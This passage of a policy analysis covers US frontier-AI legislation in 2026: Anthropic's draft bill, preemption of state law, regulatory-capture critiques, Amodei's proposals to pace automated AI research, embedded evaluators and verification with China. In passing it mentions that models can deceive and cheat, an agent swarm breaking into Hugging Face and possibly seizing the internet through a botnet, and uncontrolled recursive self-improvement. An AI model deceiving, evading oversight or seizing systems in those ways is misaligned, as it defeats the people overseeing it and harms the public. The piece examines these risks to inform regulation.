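The draft also seems to drop a useful power. Under the June framework, a developer that skipped its independent evaluation, or gave the evaluator too little access, could lose the right to release further models until it complied. If the government can stop a model only for an imminent risk, a missing evaluation could presumably lead to a fine at most. The draft also no longer treats automated AI research, the fourth risk in June, as a ground for action, though Anthropic had included it mainly because it could make the other three worse.

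The judge's role is less of a retreat. Court enforcement was one of the options in June, and Anthropic had good reason to prefer it after the Commerce Department's export controls forced its best models offline that month. The draft would also forbid any other federal agency or officer to suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule that binds even the president, but it covers only actions taken because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could perhaps avoid it by giving another reason. Going to court first could, however, delay a suspension. The House bill would let the Secretary take Heron offline the same day and argue later, whereas under Anthropic's draft it might stay online while lawyers prepared the case, unless the judge could issue a temporary order.

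Both bills are weak when safeguards are bad but disaster is not imminent. If a verifier told Heron's developer to rebuild the filter, the FRONTIER Act would give the company 14 days to describe its plans and the verifier another seven to judge them. The bill itself would not require the company to follow the advice, though later regulations might. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to press companies to close gaps in their safeguards early.

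An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represents the June framework and contains "sensible policies". The company told Reuters that the bill would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Neither statement explains the stricter trigger. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had offered but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

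### Trading state laws for a federal one

Anthropic's June framework accepted federal law in place of state law only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures and displaced only state rules on the functions it took over. The October draft appears to meet the second condition, because it would replace state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents with federal ones. It does not appear to meet the first, because the framework's strongest measure was an agency that could act directly against a significant risk, while the draft relies on a judge and requires the risk to be imminent.

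Anthropic could reply that the framework presented its enforcement measures as options to choose from. It could also note that none of the three state laws on frontier safety lets anybody stop a model, so the public would gain that power. But the public would lose the states' freedom to pass stricter laws, and that freedom matters more if AI changes as fast as Anthropic expects.

Companies want that freedom removed because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade association CCIA's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster use of AI. The companies' allies tried to get state laws overridden without offering anything in return, but in July 2025 the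 Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Since then preemption has been part of a bargain in which companies accept federal duties and Congress overrides the states in return. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as those at stake in the FRONTIER Act. Unlike the freeze in the June draft, this preemption covers only three subjects, but it has no end date.

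Democrats, who have mostly resisted preemption, won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set federal minimum standards and leave stricter state laws in force. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

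A federal floor gives companies much less. If Illinois required an outside test before release, a developer would have to take it even if federal law did not require one. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said on a 1 December panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who was on the same panel, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Butler's approach could in principle satisfy both men, but only if Congress kept updating the law.

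By early December Congress had passed none of these bills. Trahan had not released the full text of her revision, and the Senate talks had produced no bill that a committee could vote on. In November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, still described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

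### The case that the companies want a moat

In August, David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Windows at Microsoft, had made a similar charge in 2023, arguing that President Biden's executive order on AI would hand the next computing platform to the incumbents. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

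The first part of the argument is about cost. Suppose evaluations, audits and lawyers cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion but 20% for a challenger that earns $100 million, so the incumbent would gain from such a rule even though it pays too.

Plans to go public strengthen the motive. Press reports in late 2025 described both OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would pay more for those shares if a law limited new competitors and restricted officials' power to take a company's main product offline without warning, as they did in June.

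Incumbents also help write the standards. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to describe how they use "widely-accepted" industry practices, which today are mostly those of a few companies. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements with developers, and Anthropic has drafted a bill.

Advocates of open models also object that rules built around monitoring and withdrawal favor OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, over competitors that publish their models' weights and so cannot monitor or withdraw them. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. LeCun also had an interest in the outcome, since Meta had published open models.

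### Stigler's theory and the airlines

The economist George Stigler gave this suspicion its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that regulators design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to each of a few companies and costs each of millions of customers very little, so only the companies organise. After cash, established companies most value control over who may enter the market.

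Airlines were one of his examples. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which companies could fly between states, and it let in a newcomer only if it thought the public needed one. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start a scheduled domestic airline and approved none. Airlines that flew within a single state did not need its permission, and in the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost less than half as much as one of similar length from Boston to Washington. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the controls.

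California's low-fare airlines were able to enter the market while obeying the FAA's safety rules. Other airlines were kept out by the board's power to decide that the market already had enough of them. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the reported version of Anthropic's draft contains such a power. If a later bill let an agency ask whether the country needs another frontier developer, the charge of capture would become much harder to answer.

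Safety rules can still help big companies without such a power. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that stricter FDA regulation severely reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies. The largest companies suffered less, and gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost. Rules can favour incumbents even if they never asked for them. Congress tightened the drug law after thalidomide, though much of the industry had fought the bill.

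Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA who doubted that its methods would suit AI, showed why faster approval for familiar companies is weak evidence of regulatory capture. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), he modelled a regulator that learns about companies as it reviews their products. It approves familiar companies faster because it knows more about them, not because it favours them. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), he and David Moss set a higher standard of proof, under which an accuser should show what the public interest requires, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's efforts caused the move. Most accusations against AI companies establish only that they had a motive.

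### Who would pay under these bills

The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that the FRONTIER Act concentrates on the largest developers, and the costs below support this. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 100,000 H100 chips for a month. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that costs 100,000 × 720 × $2 = $144 million. A start-up that can pay this would still be in the lowest tier, where it would only have to file incident reports and a report for each release. Only the top tier needs a licensed verifier. For a company that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years, even $60 million of compliance over the same period adds 0.6%. The argument about compliance costs is therefore weak against this bill, though it would be strong against one with a much lower threshold.

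Cheaper computing will bring more developers above 10²⁶ operations. The bill lets officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. This protects small companies but reduces safety, because a cheap model below the thresholds may become as dangerous as today's best. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would have asked for thresholds that officials could lower but never raise.

Supporters also say that the rules would bind the companies that propose them. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly be in the top tier. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a rule is least burdensome for a company that already follows it. Anthropic publishes risk reports and lets outsiders test its models, so a law that required both would mainly burden competitors that do less. From the public's point of view, making those competitors do more may be the purpose of the law.

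These replies don't answer the objection about open models. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification that calls for a new risk assessment, and an emergency order cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The extra burden on open developers reflects a real difference in risk but also helps their closed competitors, so nobody can infer the companies' motives from the clause.

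### What the lobbying record shows

A company's motives are easiest to judge from its behaviour when safety and profit conflict. A company that cared only about profit would seek protection from lawsuits, support duties it already meets and oppose any power that could stop its own products. If it cared about the risks, it would sometimes accept rules that lose it money or political favour.

The two companies differed on liability. In spring 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, even if a model had helped someone use a biological weapon. Anthropic opposed it, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's support for the bill is good evidence of commercial motives, although its June blueprint rejected a blanket exemption.

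Anthropic also has the better record on preemption, at least until October. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company lobbied members of Congress in May 2025 to vote against a federal ban on state AI laws, which angered White House officials. Most of its competitors were trying to please the administration at the time. A company seeking favours would be unlikely to oppose the administration in this way.

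The October draft is the strongest evidence for the charge of self-interest, because its provisions on stopping models and on state law move away from the company's public position and towards its commercial interest. Political realism could also explain the shift, since Republicans controlled Congress in October and a bill with a court and preemption of state law had a better chance of passing.

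Spending totals are weak evidence of whether Anthropic's lobbying is self-interested. Mother Jones reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in the past year on promoting data centres in California. The data-centre spending plainly concerns its business, but the lobbying total doesn't show what it asked Congress for, because federal lobbying reports list bills and amounts but need not include the client's position. Punchbowl, as relayed by Newsquawk, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a Senate deal. The dispute was over whether the Commerce Department should have lasting powers to stop models or companies should only have to disclose risks. It is unclear from the published account whether Anthropic was holding out for the stronger powers, which would support its sincerity, or resisting them,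 which would prove the critics right.

The companies' comments on drafts would be far better evidence than their spending. Anthropic's letters on SB 1047, for example, show clause by clause what it wanted removed. Trahan's revision, which would keep the stricter state laws that Anthropic's draft would override, will provide another test. Democrats will soon have enough votes to pass it in both chambers, but not enough to overcome a filibuster or a veto on their own. Political realism will be the better explanation of Anthropic's October draft if the company supports the revision, and self-interest will be if it holds out for preemption.

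## November and December 2026: from rules on release to limits on development

On 30 November 2026, six weeks after Politico reported on Anthropic's draft bill, Amodei asked Congress for much more than the draft contained. He wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. He also wanted a legal speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI.

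### Why a test before release comes too late

Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. During that time the models help to build their successors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's own software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model with the leaky filter, finishes training it in March and plans to release it in June. If an agency tests Heron in May, the developer will already have used it for two months to help build the next model.

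How much this has sped up progress is less certain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the difference, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Fist and Khan note that Epoch AI's independent index of AI capabilities showed no recent acceleration as of August. The case for new limits therefore depends partly on a forecast of how fast AI will progress.

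### The September essay

In late July more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed an open letter asking the government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. Amodei used the same word in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build itself. He also feared that a more capable version of the swarm of agents that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He did not show how he arrived at that timeframe.

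Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens, and he thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe. His plan had three steps:

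1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way.
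3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while keeping advanced chips from them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman soon committed OpenAI to it too. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Embedded evaluators might well have helped at OpenAI, whose teams had not shared what they knew about the agents. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Access was not enough to prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when 31 supervisory findings were still open, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Evaluators who find a problem need somebody with the power to make the company fix it, and the September plan left it to later laws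 to grant that power.

The access may also be narrower than Amodei promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given evaluators access, but not to everything an employee sees, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the November essay, sets out what Amodei thinks a federal law should contain:

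1. A developer assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, test the models. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable, but must follow a defined procedure.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
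4. A model with significantly greater capabilities may not help to improve later models until a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days has passed. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds, with safeguards that a model must have at each, and blocks the training or use of models whose safeguards lag behind.

The fourth principle is aimed at what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may become possible soon and that no company should do it. Companies have used models for minor research chores for years, so he needed a rule that limited such help without banning it entirely.

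Under these rules, if Heron's developer finished training on 1 March, Heron could not work on its successor until 30 April at the earliest. Evaluators would be on site throughout, and the agency could forbid even internal use if the filter was too weak. Under Anthropic's June framework, the agency might not have acted until months after Heron's release.

The essay also reverses the October draft, as Politico described it, on two points. The draft would have let a court stop a model only if a disaster was imminent, but HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) notes that the essay's fifth principle goes beyond imminent risks. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei now says that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei adds that complying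 with the law should not protect a company from being sued.

Charlie Bullock, who had called the October draft "pretty reasonable", praised the essay but said people should judge Anthropic by its actions. He wrote that the draft is the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, and that it does none of what the essay recommends. He proposed that somebody write a strong bill and see whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has made that test easy to apply by promising that passing as much of the five principles as possible will be one of his top priorities.

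### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic will wait 14 days, not 60 to 90, before letting a new model that advances the frontier work on improving future models. Amodei calls this an experiment. The company has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

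In the sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches asks how outsiders could know that the delay happened, since Anthropic alone set both dates. The post does include some evidence that it happened, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. A false statement in the prospectus would expose the company to lawsuits. The delay is therefore probably real, but Anthropic had decided on it weeks before the essay. Outsiders can't check the 14-day wait either, unless the embedded evaluators do. Anthropic exempts safety research from the wait and decides which research qualifies.

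In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much these steps would delay AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. In the group's model, a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. All these estimates are very uncertain.

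### How far the control rod comparison goes

In June Amodei modelled his proposals on aviation and reserved the nuclear comparison for more powerful systems. The November principles are already closer to nuclear regulation, which starts before construction and keeps inspectors on site. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod because it would give people time to study a model before it helps build the next, and would keep that loop from running out of control.

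In a reactor, each fission releases neutrons that cause further fissions. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Power is steady when *k* is 1 and grows when *k* is above 1. Control rods reduce *k* by absorbing neutrons.

A waiting period lengthens the time between generations of models without reducing how much each model contributes to the next. Reactors depend on a similar delay. Most neutrons cause the next fission within about a ten-thousandth of a second, but a small share, less than 1%, emerge seconds later. If each fission caused an average of 1.001 others (*k* = 1.001) and there were no delayed neutrons, power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The delayed neutrons slow the rise to one or two per cent a second, which gives operators time to move the control rods.

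The same arithmetic shows what a waiting period could do. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to build and can't be built without the one before. A 90-day wait would then cut the number of generations from about three a year to fewer than two. If automation reduced the building time to ten days, the same wait would cut the number from 36 to fewer than four. The rule therefore slows development most when development is fastest, as a safety measure should. With a ten-day building time, a 14-day wait would still allow about 15 generations a year.

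But the calculation overstates the rule's effect. Older models can keep working during the wait, and a company can try to make each generation a bigger jump. It could also improve a model in steps too small to count as "significantly greater", a problem medical regulators call predicate creep.

To enforce a waiting period, an inspector has to know when training ended and what the model has worked on since, but doesn't have to measure speed. The fifth principle is harder to apply because an agency would have to measure how capable a model is and decide how much capability is too much. Reactor operators have instruments that count neutrons and shut the reactor down if power rises too quickly.

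Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a candidate for such an instrument on 22 November. Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and perplexity measures how well they do it. Its logarithm is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. Lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a value that none will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

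Perplexity is hard to fake on text that a model has never seen, but it doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they are almost three years apart, because the progress between them came from later stages of training. OpenAI also measured perplexity on its own internal code, so other companies can't be compared without a shared test set.

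People also can't tell from a score what a model will be able to do. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know which, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. A limit at 0.7 would be a reasonable precaution, but the number would be a convention, like compute thresholds.

Amodei names CAISI as the agency for the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described it in July as technically strong but short of money and influence. Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times its funding, and in June the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. METR risks having too much influence, because so many people trust it that it could end up judging nearly everyone. It showed some independence in May, when METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk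 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report's staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions.

### Too weak or too strong?

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under a ban, regulators would not have to decide how fast development can safely go, but they would still have to decide which systems are covered. Models already outperform people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others, so applying the definition would take nearly as much measurement as applying Amodei's thresholds.

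Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first depends on what other countries do. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would support a pause that everyone joined. His answer would show how much the other two reasons matter to him.

Other critics accept a regulator but doubt these rules. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, says that nothing in the essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the critical level of capability. Anthropic's 14-day waits would then add 84 days. The 60- to 90-day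 waits would add 12 to 18 months if every generation waited in turn, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

Two of Lifland's colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, object to judging models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector can measure. Like a compute threshold, a cap would have to fall as algorithms improve. Lifland still supports a power to block models, because companies should not be the ones to weigh the risks of their own products.

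Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch. Officials could abuse such a switch, but they already have one, as the June export controls on Anthropic's models showed, and CAISI's scientists seem to have had little say in its use. A law with a set procedure would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does, if it also stopped them from bypassing that procedure.

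Le Pogam also expects the incumbents to write the rules and shut out newcomers. HotAir quotes a critic who says Anthropic's sample bill set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. In June, Anthropic had combined that figure with a minimum for revenue or research spending, which would exempt most start-ups. The critic is right if the sample bill has no such minimum.

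The waiting period gives less reason to suspect that Anthropic mainly wants to slow its rivals. A law would certainly slow Google, which released four Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. But the rule most burdens the companies that gain most from automating research, and Anthropic appears to be one of them, based on METR's estimate.

Fist and Khan see a different drawback, since delays could hold back new medicines and other benefits. They would set thresholds in advance and push any company that crossed one to move researchers and chips from the riskiest work to safety or to wider use of existing models. That would limit the loss of benefits, though somebody would still have to choose the thresholds.

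Trump could veto any of these laws. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as better protection against the theft of models, to have a better chance.

### China, and what inspectors could verify there

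An American law would not bind Chinese developers. HotAir points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, came within a point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Two days before the September essay, Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, published a road map to recursive self-improvement. China's foreign ministry dismissed talk of a slowdown as "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

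Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. In Lifland's model, the 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If China did not slow down at all, the American lead would shrink to between one and eight and a half months. The United States would keep most of its lead if it is now near 12 months ahead, but would lose most of it if it is closer to six. Lifland thinks safety requires many years, far longer than the lead would last, and therefore wants an agreement with China.

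Amodei would protect the lead by tightening controls on chips and preventing the theft and unauthorised copying of American models. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing the weights of American models, in which case racing ahead would help China too. A delay could even preserve some of the lead if developers used it to protect their weights, as Anthropic says it did with part of its own delay.

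An agreement would need checks that neither side could easily cheat. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the government to develop verification technology for agreements between parties that distrust each other. Inspectors could start with large training runs, which are hard to hide. With access to data centres, they could also count chips and compare the total with a cap.

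They could not tell from a chip count whether a new model was answering customers or designing its successor. They would need access to the laboratory's records and staff to check a waiting period, and they would have to run the model to check a limit on perplexity. HotAir doubts that any Chinese company would admit Western auditors, and American companies would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese ones. Caps on computing power therefore look more promising for a treaty than the waiting period Amodei wants at home, even though he prefers thresholds to caps.

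So far, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not require either country to admit inspectors.
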